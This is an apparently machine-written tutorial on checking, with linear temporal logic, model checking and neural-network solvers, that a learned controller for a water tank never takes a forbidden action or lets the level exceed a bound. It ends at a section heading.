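# Checking with linear temporal logic that a learned controller never takes an action or exceeds a bound

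## What it means to prove that a controller never does something

Model checking is a method for deciding whether every possible run of a system satisfies a logical formula. The user gives a program, called a model checker, the formula and a model of the system. The program either reports that the formula holds or returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. In *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe the method as routine at organisations from hardware vendors to government agencies. It also applies when a trained neural network makes the system's decisions. In that case, people often want to check that the network never takes a certain action or that some quantity never exceeds a limit.

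Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for claims such as "the controller never does this." Such a claim covers runs that nobody has observed and runs of unlimited length, so it needs a proof. The proof needs exact definitions, which can all be illustrated with a small water tank.

### A tank and its controller

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, and it has rules for how its state changes. The controller, called a policy in machine learning, is a function from observations to actions. A learned controller is produced by training and is usually a neural network. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which each action changes the plant's state and the controller uses an observation of the new state to choose the next action.

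In the example, the plant is a tank whose level x is a whole number and starts at 4. In each step, the controller adds a units of water, where a is 2 (pump), 0 (idle) or 3 (boost). Then the environment, meaning whoever draws water from the tank, removes d units, where the demand d is 0 or 1. The next level is x + a − d. The controller cannot influence d, and the example doesn't specify how often d is 1.

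The controller is a network small enough to write out. It computes one score for each action:

- pump: ReLU(6 − x)
- boost: ReLU(x − 7)
- idle: 0.5

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The controller chooses the action with the highest score, and it chooses idle if there is a tie.

| Level x | Pump | Idle | Boost | Action |
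|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | pump |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | pump |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | idle |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | idle |
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | boost |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | boost |

So the network pumps at every level up to 5, idles at 6 and 7, and boosts from 8 upwards. (Ties occur only at levels 5.5 and 7.5, so the tie rule never applies at a whole-number level.) Boosting a full tank is plainly a bad rule, but training can leave such rules in place at levels the training data seldom reached. Once the water reached level 8, it would rise by 2 or 3 units at every step and never come down, because a boost adds 3 units and demand removes at most 1.

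Two questions about the tank need an answer. Does the controller ever boost? And does the level stay at or below 8?

One property is about an action and the other about a quantity in the plant, but for this tank the level stays within its limit exactly when the controller never boosts. This is because a boost lifts the level to at least 10, and the network boosts at any level above 8. The table of scores shows that the network would boost at 8, but not whether a loop that starts at 4 ever reaches that level.

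### States, steps and traces

A model checker works on a transition system, a description of everything the system can do. Cunha (2017), in *Model Checking*, gives the usual definition, under the name Kripke structure, as a tuple (S, I, R, L):

- S is a finite set of states.
- I is the set of initial states, a subset of S.
- R is the set of permitted steps, each a pair of states (s, s′).
- L assigns to each state the set of atomic propositions true in it. An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact, such as "the action is boost".

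R must be total, meaning that every state has at least one successor, so no run can get stuck. To describe a system that halts, a modeller lets its last state repeat forever. Amir Pnueli had used much the same structure forty years earlier in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which defines a system by its states, its transition relation and an initial state, and allows infinitely many states.

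The tank's states are the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its only initial state is 4. Because there are infinitely many levels, the tank fits Pnueli's definition better than Cunha's, unless the loop visits only finitely many of them. Each level has two successors, one for d = 0 and one for d = 1, so the system is nondeterministic. The nondeterminism comes from the demand, whereas in Pnueli's programs it came from a scheduler that could let any of several processors move next. R includes both transitions and assigns no likelihood to either.

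The labels are the action that the network selects at a level and the comparisons, such as x ≤ 8, that hold there. For example, L(4) contains "pump" and "x ≤ 8", while L(9) contains "boost" but not "x ≤ 8". An action can label a state because this network's choice depends only on the level.

A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows permitted steps. If demand is always 1, the tank's run is 4, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5 and so on. If demand is always 0, it is 4, 6, 6, 6 and so on. The trace of a run is the sequence of its states' label sets. When demand is always 1, the trace begins pump, pump, idle, pump, idle, with "x ≤ 8" true in each state. A state is reachable if some run passes through it.

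Traces can lose information. Levels 6 and 7 both carry the labels "idle" and "x ≤ 8", so a trace does not distinguish them unless the modeller adds a label such as "x = 6". Because formulas refer only to labels, the modeller has to decide early which facts to record.

Pnueli remarked that his definition of a system also covers programs that move physical objects (he mentions driving robots), general engineering systems and biological systems, provided that they change in discrete steps. The tank meets this condition because it is defined to change in discrete steps.

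### The formulas of LTL

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. We write the trace as A₀A₁A₂…, where A₀ is the set of labels at the start. "The trace from i" is what is left after dropping the first i label sets.

| Formula | Reading | True of the trace when |
|---|---|---|
| p | p, now | p is in A₀ |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false of the trace |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both are true of the trace |
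| X φ | next φ | φ is true of the trace from 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true of the trace from i, for some i ≥ 0 |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true of the trace from i, for every i ≥ 0 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | for some i ≥ 0, ψ is true of the trace from i, and φ is true of the trace from k for every k < i |

Some authors write F as a diamond and G as a box. The two operators are duals, so G φ means the same as ¬F ¬φ, and "always not" is the same claim as "not eventually". F is a special case of U, since F φ means "true until φ".

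Under constant demand, the tank's trace has levels 4, 5, 6, 5, 6. X pump is true of this trace because the controller pumps at 5. The controller idles at 6, so F idle is true and G pump is false. Pump U idle is true because the controller pumps twice and then idles. Operators also nest. G F idle is true when the controller idles infinitely often, as it does on this trace.

The index i starts at 0, so the present counts as part of the future, and G ¬bad forbids the bad event at the first step too. Pnueli made this choice deliberately when he adapted an older logic of tenses. His paper used only two temporal operators, F and G. Clarke and colleagues note that adding X and U produced the logic now called LTL.

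A system satisfies a formula when all its traces do, so it can fail both a formula and its negation. From level 4 the tank goes to 6 or to 5, depending on demand. Some traces therefore satisfy X (x = 6) and others do not, so the tank satisfies neither X (x = 6) nor ¬X (x = 6). For the same reason, LTL cannot express that a bad run exists. To find out whether a boost is possible, a user has to try to prove that it never happens and see whether the checker returns a counterexample.

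### Invariants, safety and liveness

Both tank questions are about invariants. An invariant is a condition on single states that holds in every reachable state. In LTL it has the form G φ, where φ contains no temporal operator. Pnueli ranked specifications by how many time variables they need when written out in full. Invariance is the simplest kind because it needs only one variable, t, to state that φ holds at every time t. His examples include a program that never divides by zero and two programs that are never in their critical sections at the same time. His closest example to the tank is a buffer shared by a producer and a consumer, for which he proves that the number of items n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ N, where N is the buffer's capacity.

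Safety properties are a wider class than invariants. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so within some finite initial part, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. Every invariant is a safety property, because a run that breaks it does so at a particular state. "The controller never pumps three times in a row" is a safety property but not an invariant, because a violation is clear by the third pump but can only be detected by looking at three successive states.

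Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* describes liveness properties as assertions that execution eventually reaches some desirable state. More exactly, a property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can still continue into a run that satisfies it. A textbook chapter, *An introduction to model checking* (2008), uses a lift to contrast safety with liveness. The safety property is that the lift never leaves the legal range of floors, and the liveness property is that every request eventually gets served.

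The tank does not satisfy the liveness property F (x = 6), "the level is eventually 6". Suppose demand is 1 in the first step and 0 afterwards. The level goes from 4 to 5, then to 7, where it stays forever because the controller idles and nobody draws water. This run violates the formula, but no finite part of it shows the violation, because at any moment a demand of 1 could still bring the level down to 6. Adding a deadline ("the level is 6 at some point within ten steps") turns the claim into a safety property, because any violation is then visible after ten steps.

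Every property of runs, including every property LTL can express, is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. "Never" claims are purely safety properties, which makes them easier to check because any violation can be shown in finitely many steps.

### Where the method came from

Before model checking, verifying a program meant writing a proof, and the prevailing style of proof dated from the 1960s. Emerson recalls in Clarke and colleagues that the work was tedious and demanded ingenuity, and that even a short program might need a long proof. This style suited programs that start, compute a result and stop. In 1977 Pnueli was concerned with programs such as operating systems, which are supposed to keep responding for ever and halt only when something abnormal happens. A controller is a program of this sort. Temporal logic let him state correct behaviour over time without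 putting an explicit clock into every formula.

Most of his paper is about proof rules, but the last part sketches a procedure that a machine could follow to check systems with finitely many states. To check that p always leads eventually to q, the procedure deletes every state where q holds and looks for an infinite run through the remaining states, starting from one where p holds.

Clarke and Emerson turned mechanical checking into a general method. They presented it at a workshop in 1981, and the proceedings published it the next year as *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982). Clarke's slides on the period, *The Birth of Model Checking*, reproduce the central claim that "proof construction is unnecessary" for finite-state concurrent systems, because a machine can determine whether the system meets its specification.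 Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method in France. Clarke and Emerson's paper used a branching-time logic, in which each temporal operator is paired with "for all futures" or "for some future". Algorithms for LTL came later.

Emerson remembers that model checking initially met with confusion and disinterest, and that many people were convinced it could not work well in practice. Edsger Dijkstra later called it "an acceptable crutch". The early checker EMC did not return counterexamples when a "for all futures" property failed. Michael Browne added them to its successor, MCB, in 1984, and Clarke reports that some people now use model checkers for counterexamples alone.

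The standard textbook is *Model checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and Peled, 1999). Daniel Kroening and Helmut Veith joined as authors for the second edition (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2018), which has chapters on methods that use a propositional logic solver to do the search.

### What a proof covers and test episodes do not

People usually check a learned controller by running it many times and watching what it does. Each test episode runs the closed loop for a fixed number of steps under one sequence of demands. A single episode with a boost would show that the tank controller can boost, but no number of episodes without one would prove that it never does.

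An episode of 100 steps involves 100 demands, each 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A billion test episodes try at most a billion of them, roughly one in 10²¹. Even testing every 100-step sequence would not prove that the controller never does something, because it could still do it at step 101.

Clean test episodes can still limit the plausible failure rate statistically. If N independent episodes show no failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N per episode. For 10,000 clean episodes that is 0.03 per cent, which is still compatible with 300 failures in a million episodes of use. The limit also holds only for the pattern of demand used in testing. Suppose another controller had a fault that appears after thirty steps in a row without demand. If testers drew each demand by tossing a fair coin, a thirty-step episode would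 have about one chance in a billion of exposing the fault, but in use it would appear within the first week of a holiday that left a town without demand.

A proof can cover every run because it works on states. The tank's next level depends only on its present level and the next demand, so all runs that reach level 6 have the same possible futures. Checking level 6 once covers all of those runs, and if there are few reachable levels, a short search covers infinitely many runs of infinite length. In the foreword to *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), Kim Guldstrand Larsen describes the method as "systematic inspection of all states of the model".

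Testing has an advantage over proof because a test on the real tank involves the real pump, the real pipes and anything the designers forgot. A proof covers only the model. If actual demand can reach 2, or the tank has a leak, a proof that assumes d = 0 or 1 guarantees nothing about the real tank. The requirements can also be wrong. Katoen (2013) warns students in *Introduction to Model Checking* that verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, is not validation, which checks whether those requirements were the right ones. For example, a correct proof that the level stays at or below 8 would not rule out a spill if the tank overflows at 7.

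### Yes-or-no claims and probabilities

The properties so far have been qualitative, meaning that each is either true or false of the system. A quantitative question asks for a probability, such as how likely a boost is within the next thousand steps. Answering it takes more than a transition system, because we must also specify how likely each demand is.

The word "qualitative" has other uses. Pnueli calls a statement qualitative if it concerns the order of events, and quantitative if it concerns the time between them, such as whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. In the "Qualitative Properties" section of their chapter on probabilistic systems, Baier and Katoen use the term for events of probability 0 or 1.

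A formula can be true with probability 1 without being true on every run. Let each demand on the tank be an independent toss of a fair coin. The level then reaches 6 at some point with probability 1, because a demand of 1 eventually takes it down from 7. But F (x = 6) is false of the tank, because a formula is true of a system in LTL only if it is true of every run. The run that goes 4, 5, 7 and stays at 7 never reaches 6, and it is a run of the transition system even though its probability is 0.

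The difference disappears for safety properties. Any violation occurs within a finite sequence of steps. If every step in the model has a probability above 0, so does that sequence, because its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. A safety property therefore has probability 1 exactly when no run violates it. To prove that a boost has probability 0, all we need to know about demand is that it can be 0 or 1 at every step. A weaker claim, such as that the controller boosts less than once in a million steps, also depends on how often people draw water.

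## Writing "never" and "stays below" as formulas

In LTL, "the controller never boosts" is ¬F boost, or equivalently G ¬boost, and "the tank level stays at or below 8" is G (x ≤ 8). But it is easy to write a similar-looking formula that means something else.

### Why "not eventually" equals "always not"

The equivalence of ¬F a and G ¬a follows from the definitions of the operators. Take any trace A₀A₁A₂… and any action a.

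1. F a is true of the trace when a is in Aᵢ for some i ≥ 0.
2. So ¬F a is true when there is no such i.
3. In that case a is missing from Aᵢ for every i ≥ 0.
4. Then ¬a is true of the trace from i, for every i ≥ 0, which is the definition of G ¬a.

The argument works for any label, so it also covers bounds. G (x ≤ 8) is equivalent to ¬F (x > 8), and a run violates both exactly when it reaches a level of 9 or more.

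The order of the symbols matters. F ¬a is true if the controller does something other than a at some step. The tank satisfies F ¬boost with its first action, pump, and a controller that boosted at every second step would satisfy it too. F ¬a is the negation of G a ("the controller always does a"), so a proof of it rules out only runs in which the controller does a at every step.

### Asking whether an action can ever occur

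No LTL formula states that a run with a boost exists, so a user checks ¬F boost to find out whether the controller ever boosts. If the check passes, the controller never boosts. Otherwise, the model checker returns a run with a boost, which the user can replay to see how the boost came about.

Computation tree logic (CTL), the branching-time logic in the textbook by Clarke, Grumberg and Peled, can express that a is reachable. EF a is true of a state if some run from that state reaches a, and AG ¬a is true if none does, so exactly one of the two is true of any given state. A system satisfies the LTL formula G ¬a exactly when AG ¬a is true of all its initial states. If only some of the initial states can lead to a, neither EF a nor AG ¬a is true of all of them, so a failed check of EF a does not show that a is impossible.

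A tempting shortcut in LTL is to check F a and, if it fails, conclude that a never happens. This is a mistake, because F a fails as soon as one run avoids a. Level 7 in the tank shows the problem:

- F (x = 7) fails, because with constant demand the run is 4, 5, 6, 5, 6 and so on.
- ¬F (x = 7) fails, because a demand of 1 followed by a demand of 0 gives a run that begins 4, 5, 7.

So level 7 is possible but not inevitable, and it takes both checks to find that out.

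| Question | LTL | CTL | A failure returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a impossible? | G ¬a | AG ¬a | a finite run that reaches a |
| Is a inevitable? | F a | AF a | an endless run that avoids a |

The last column differs because liveness properties have no finite counterexamples, as Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi point out in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*. A checker can present the endless run as a lasso, a finite path that returns to one of its earlier states and can therefore repeat forever. The lasso against F (x = 7) is 4, 5, 6, 5.

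Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, search for lassos in systems where neural networks, some of them with memory, act in an uncertain environment. Their definitions require a formula to hold on every path, as here. In one proof, however, they conclude from a lasso against F φ that the system "will never satisfy φ", which the lasso shows for only one run. Their result that ψ U φ also fails is still correct, because the same run violates ψ U φ. They also correctly infer from a proof of G ¬φ that F φ fails.

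### Labels, offsets and bounds

The tank's levels can be labelled with actions only because the network's action depends on the level alone. If a controller has memory or acts at random, the same level can lead to different actions, so the modeller has to include the action in the state, for example as the pair (6, idle). The basic facts in Hosseini and colleagues' logic are linear inequalities over the environment's state. A bound on the level can be written directly as such an inequality, but a claim about an action needs an extra state variable to record the action.

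That variable can hold either the upcoming action or the last one. The choice doesn't affect G ¬boost, provided that the variable doesn't start out as "boost", because any boost appears under both conventions, one step apart. It does matter when a formula mentions both an action and a level, as in G (x = 6 → ¬pump). This formula is true of the tank if "pump" labels the upcoming action, since the network idles at 6, but false if "pump" labels the last action, since the run that begins 4, 6 reaches 6 by pumping. With last-action labels, the claim that the network never pumps at 6 becomes G (x = 6 → X ¬pump).

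The step where counting starts can also differ. Hosseini and colleagues define G from the present step onwards, but when they write out "always, for k steps" in a proof, their conjunction runs from step 1 to step k, which leaves out the present step, step 0. The tank's level starts at 4 and is at least 5 from step 1 on, so it falsifies G (x ≥ 5), but a check that began at step 1 would pass.

The choice between ≤ and < also matters. For whole-number levels, G (x < 8) means G (x ≤ 7), which is a stronger claim than G (x ≤ 8). For real-valued quantities, < and ≤ differ only at the limit itself, but that can change the verdict. The exact method of Hosseini and colleagues finds the largest value the quantity can take after a given number of steps and compares it with the limit. If that value equals the limit, the system satisfies ≤ and violates <. The requirement should determine the choice, so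 the formula needs < if the tank spills at 8 and ≤ if it can hold 8 units.

### Episodes that end

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but training environments usually run in episodes that end. One remedy is to repeat the final state forever, as *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) does for programs that terminate. This doesn't change whether G ¬a holds, because repetition adds no new labels, but it can change the result for formulas that count steps. Suppose the property is that the controller never pumps three times in a row, and an episode stops at level 5, where the label is "pump". Repeating the last state produces an endless series of pumps, so the checker reports a violation that never happened. The modeller can avoid this by sending each finished episode to an extra state labelled "done", with no action, and repeating that state instead.

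Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, considers formulas built with G, "and" and "or", in which negation applies only to facts about single states. He shows that if such a formula is true of a trace, it stays true when states are repeated and when states after the first are removed. The invariant G ¬boost has this form, so if a run satisfies it, a log of every tenth step does too. But the log can satisfy G ¬boost when the full run does not, because the boost may have happened at a step that wasn't recorded.

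The other remedy is to change the logic to LTL over finite traces (LTLf), which keeps the operators but evaluates them only up to the last step. G φ then means that φ holds at every step of the episode, and X φ requires that a next step exists. Chevallier and Whyte (2022) use LTLf formulas as training constraints in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*. They point out that ¬X p and X ¬p are equivalent on infinite traces, but at the last step of a finite trace the first is true and the second is false. So G (pump → X ¬boost), meant as "a boost never directly follows a pump", fails on every episode that ends with a pump. The correct version is G (pump → ¬X boost). They also note that Innes and Ramamoorthy, whose work on robot training they extend, had used finite traces without discussing it.

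*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) describes another reading, in which a finite-trace formula must hold on every nonempty prefix of a trace. G ¬a keeps its meaning, but F a now requires a at the first step, because the shortest prefix contains only that step. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that this reading can express every safety property that LTL can.

Whichever convention the modeller picks, they must also decide what the end of an episode represents. If a training environment cuts every episode off after 200 steps, a proof about its episodes covers only 200 steps of operation. Verifying a controller that will run without interruption requires a model without the cut-off. Worse, if a simulator ends the episode as soon as the level exceeds 8 and doesn't record that last level, no trace contains a violation, so G (x ≤ 8) passes whatever the controller does.

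### Conditions and order

Many rules forbid an action only in certain circumstances.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never a while p holds | G (p → ¬a) |
| Never a in the step after p | G (p → X ¬a) |
| Never a from the moment p first holds | G (p → G ¬a) |
| Never a before b | ¬a W b |

The arrow means "if...then", so p → ¬a is true whenever p is false, and G (p → ¬a) passes if p never holds. One common mistake is to omit the G, so that the formula constrains only the first step. Another is to write G (p ∧ ¬a), which requires p to hold at every step, and that is rarely what people want.

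The operator W in the last row is "weak until". φ W ψ is true if φ U ψ is true or if φ holds forever. Ordinary until is wrong for "never a before b", because ¬a U b also requires b to happen. Chevallier and Whyte give the example of a robot learning to pour with the rule "don't tip the cup until you are above the bowl". A robot that never gets above the bowl and never tips the cup has obeyed this rule. In the tank, ¬boost W (x = 7) is true, because the only levels possible before the first 7 are 4, 5 and 6, and the network boosts at none of them. ¬boost U (x = 7) is false, because the run 4, 5, 6, 5, 6… never reaches 7.

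Sistla uses U for weak until, as do Chevallier and Whyte, while Hosseini and colleagues use it for strong until. Anyone copying a formula from a paper into a tool should therefore check the definition of U first.

¬a W b also permits a in the same step as the first b. The tank satisfies ¬idle W (x ≥ 6), "never idle before the level is at least 6", even though the network idles in the step where the level first reaches 6 or more. If b must come strictly before a, the formula is b R ¬a, where the release operator R requires ¬a up to and including the first step where b holds. The tank violates (x ≥ 6) R ¬idle because the network idles in that first step.

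The formula ¬a W b imposes nothing after the first b. In Sistla's example, a system must not allocate a resource before somebody requests it. After one request, ¬alloc W request allows any number of allocations. To require a new request before each later allocation, Sistla adds G (alloc → X (¬alloc W request)).

### Bad prefixes and safety formulas

All four rules in the table express safety properties when a, b and p are facts about single states. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, a property P is a set of traces. P is a safety property if every trace outside P begins with a finite sequence of steps that no trace in P begins with.

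Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi call those first i steps a bad prefix in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2010). The bad prefixes of G ¬boost are the finite sequences that contain a boost. The bad prefixes of ¬a W b are the finite sequences in which a occurs at some step and b has not occurred by then.

A sequence is a bad prefix only if every conceivable continuation violates the formula, including continuations the system could never produce. If the tank's level were 8, the network would boost, so a violation of G (x ≤ 8) would already be certain. But a sequence ending at 8 is not yet a bad prefix, because the definition also counts continuations in which the level stays at 8, so the bad prefix includes the next step, when the level exceeds 8.

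Alpern and Schneider observe that combining safety properties with "and" or "or" gives another safety property, but negating one may not. Negating G ¬a gives F a, a liveness property. The negation of a safety property is called a co-safety property. Every trace that satisfies a co-safety property has a good prefix, after which no continuation can make the property false. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) states that each bad prefix for φ is a good prefix for ¬φ. One finite run with a boost therefore violates G ¬boost and satisfies F boost.

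Strong until is neither a safety nor a liveness property in general. Alpern and Schneider split it into a safety part ("no a before b") and a liveness part ("b eventually happens"). A user who writes U where W would be enough adds a liveness claim, and some of the resulting counterexamples will be infinite.

Most safety formulas can be recognised from their syntax. The test starts by moving every negation inwards until it applies only to atomic propositions, so that ¬F becomes G ¬, ¬G becomes F ¬, and the negation of an until becomes a release. If no F or U remains, the formula is a safety formula. This follows from Sistla's theorem that facts about single states are safety formulas and that "and", "or", X, W and G preserve safety, since release can be rewritten with W. The test misses some safety formulas, such as G p ∧ F p, which contains an F but is equivalent to G p. Sistla also showed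 that deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete, which means that it needs only a moderate amount of memory but that every known algorithm can take exponential time.

A safety property can be checked without fairness assumptions. F (x = 6) fails for the tank only because demand might stay at 0 forever once the level is 7. If we assume that demand is 1 infinitely often, which is a fairness assumption, the formula becomes true. If G ¬boost fails, no fairness assumption can make it true, because, as Sistla notes, all fair runs satisfy a safety property exactly when all runs do. In the tank, any finite sequence of demands can continue fairly, so a run that has already boosted has a fair continuation, which also violates G ¬boost.

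### Turning a conditional claim into an invariant

Invariants are the easiest safety properties to check, and adding a little memory to the model can turn conditional claims about order into invariants.

Take ¬idle W (x = 7), "the controller never idles before the level has been 7". The run that begins 4, 5, 7, 6 idles at 6 without breaking the rule, whereas the run that begins 4, 6 idles at 6 and breaks it. The level alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. So we add one bit, seen7, which starts as "no", switches to "yes" in the step where the level is 7, and never switches back. A state is now a pair of a level and a bit:

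- The first run becomes (4, no), (5, no), (7, yes), (6, yes).
- The second becomes (4, no), (6, no).

The original formula is true of a run exactly when G (idle → seen7) is true of the extended run. G (idle → seen7) is an invariant, and the state (6, no) violates it, so the tank does not satisfy the claim.

A formula that depends on past steps can be checked with a monitor, a small finite machine that reads the labels as the run proceeds. For "never pumps three times in a row", the monitor is a counter that goes up by 1 with each pump, returns to 0 after any other action, and stays at 3 once it gets there. The invariant is that the counter stays below 3. In the general construction, Kupferman and Vardi build an automaton that accepts the bad prefixes of the formula, run it in step with the system, and check that it never reaches an accepting state. They also cite an equivalent form from Manna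 and Pnueli, in which every safety formula is written as G φ, where φ refers only to the present and the past. The monitor stores as much of the past as is required to evaluate φ.

A single bit at most doubles the number of states, and the counter multiplies it by at most four. Long formulas can add far more states, since an automaton that accepts every bad prefix may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi avoid this by using a smaller automaton that accepts at least one bad prefix of each violating run instead of all of them. Their example is G (p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)). A step without p is already a bad prefix, because no next step can satisfy both q and ¬q, but the smaller automaton detects the contradiction only one step later. The counterexample is slightly longer, and the verdict is the same. This method fails for a few formulas, which they call pathologically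 safe. They regard such formulas as needlessly complicated and don't expect to see them often.

A monitor must observe the system without restricting it, so it needs exactly one next state for every possible set of labels. If the modeller forgets a case, the combined model loses every run that passes through that case, and the check misses any violations on those runs. The monitor must also update at the right step. If seen7 switched one step late, idling at the first 7 would wrongly count as a violation of the invariant.

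The same monitor can run beside a controller in use, which Sistla suggests for systems where a proof isn't feasible. It can report a violation of G ¬boost but can never confirm the formula, because every finite run without a boost could still continue with one. For G F idle ("the controller idles infinitely often"), it can report neither satisfaction nor violation. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024), following earlier work, calls a prefix ugly if no finite extension turns it into a good or a bad prefix, and every finite prefix of a trace is ugly for this formula.

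Some formulas outside the safety class still allow partial monitoring. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) defines a property as "bad monitorable" if it has at least one bad prefix or is true of every trace, and proves that all safety properties are bad monitorable. The formula ¬boost U (x = 7) is also bad monitorable, although it is not a safety property. A monitor for it can detect a boost that happens before the level reaches 7, but it can never detect that the level will fail to reach 7.

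## Checking the network alone or the whole control loop

A claim such as G ¬boost is about the closed loop, but a user can also check the network alone. A one-step check determines whether any input in a given region makes the network produce the forbidden output. A closed-loop check determines whether any run of the plant and controller together reaches the forbidden action or state. The one-step check needs no model of the plant, so it usually takes much less computation. But it can only express claims about the network's outputs. The tank network outputs scores, not levels, so a one-step check cannot express G (x ≤ 8).

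*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls checking the network alone step-wise and checking the whole control loop multi-step. It defines a step-wise problem by a network, a set of admissible inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. The network violates the property if it maps at least one admissible input to an unsafe output.

### Solving a one-step query

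Suppose we ask a solver whether the tank network boosts at any level from 6 to 7. Solvers usually treat the input as a real number, so the region also contains levels such as 6.3. A proof for the whole region therefore covers the integer levels, 6 and 7.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, the solver uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it does the opposite. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

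| Region | Input to pump's ReLU | Pump score | Input to boost's ReLU | Boost score | Idle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | −1 to 0 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 to 8 | −2 to 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

On levels 6 to 7 the boost score is always below the idle score, so the network never boosts there. On levels 6 to 8 the boost score may be above or below 0.5, and the intervals don't show whether the network ever boosts there.

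An exact answer requires an exact description of the ReLU. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a ReLU stably inactive if its input is never positive in the region, and stably active if its input is never negative. In both cases the ReLU is linear there: its output is 0 or equals its input. Any other ReLU is unstable and needs one binary variable. Let z be its input, y its output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on z. Then y = ReLU(z) exactly when some b, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies four inequalities:

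- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − l(1 − b)
- y ≤ u·b

If b is 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the first gives y = z. If b is 0, the fourth becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) can search for a violating input.

For the tank on levels 6 to 8, the pump ReLU is stably inactive, so only the boost ReLU needs a binary variable, b. Its input is z = x − 7, with bounds l = −1 and u = 1. The network boosts if the boost score y is above 0.5. With b = 0 the score is 0, so there is no solution. With b = 1 the score is x − 7, which is above 0.5 at every level above 7.5. The solver might return 7.8, but the tank's level is always a whole number. If the modeller requires x to be a whole number, the only solution is level 8, with a boost score of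 1.

Allowing b to take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem much easier but no longer exact. At level 7, b = 0.5 permits a boost score of 0.5, although the network computes 0. The relaxed constraints over-approximate the network, so if they rule out a boost, the network never boosts, but a violation they permit may be one the network never produces. Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier incomplete if it works from such an approximation and complete if it works from the exact set of outputs. A complete verifier can still fail to answer within a time limit.

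The bounds l and u also affect how long the search takes, because tighter bounds make more ReLUs stable. Tjeng and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they computed bounds for all valid images instead of the small region in the query, the mean time for the main search rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Their method starts with interval arithmetic and uses slower, tighter linear-programming bounds only for ReLUs that are still unstable. *SART* (2026) restates the binary encoding and builds on it with a method intended to reduce the number of binary variables.

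### Splitting and its worst case

Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that different parts of the network depend on the same input. On levels 5 to 8, the pump score and the boost score each range from 0 to 1, so the intervals allow both to be positive at once. A solver can rule this out by splitting on pump's ReLU:

- If it is active, then x ≤ 6. The input to boost's ReLU is at most −1, so the boost score is 0.
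- If it is inactive, the pump score is 0.

One split is enough here because fixing one ReLU also determines the other in the cases that matter. But in the worst case, n ReLUs require 2ⁿ cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that avoids most of the splits. It extends the simplex method, which adjusts variables step by step until they satisfy a set of linear constraints. Reluplex represents each ReLU by an input variable and an output variable, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations as the search proceeds and splits a ReLU only after five repairs. After splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the solver could often eliminate all the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries about aircraft controllers. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three and timed out on the other five, which required splitting.

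Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a violating input is NP-complete for networks with ReLUs. It is in NP because running the network once is enough to check a proposed input. To show that it is NP-hard, they translate any 3-SAT problem into a network. In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three literals, which are variables or their negations, and at least one of them must be true.

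1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x.
2. For a clause with literals p, q and r, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
3. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. The query asks whether the sum can equal n.

The inputs must not take values between 0 and 1, because if every input were 0.5, every clause would evaluate to 1, even for an unsatisfiable problem. Katz and colleagues add a constraint meant to keep each input x within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. It requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. But this expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the constraint allows 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, for x between 0 and 1, fixes this because only 0 and 1 satisfy it. The conclusion therefore stands, and a method that answered every one-step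 query quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

### When a one-step failure does no harm

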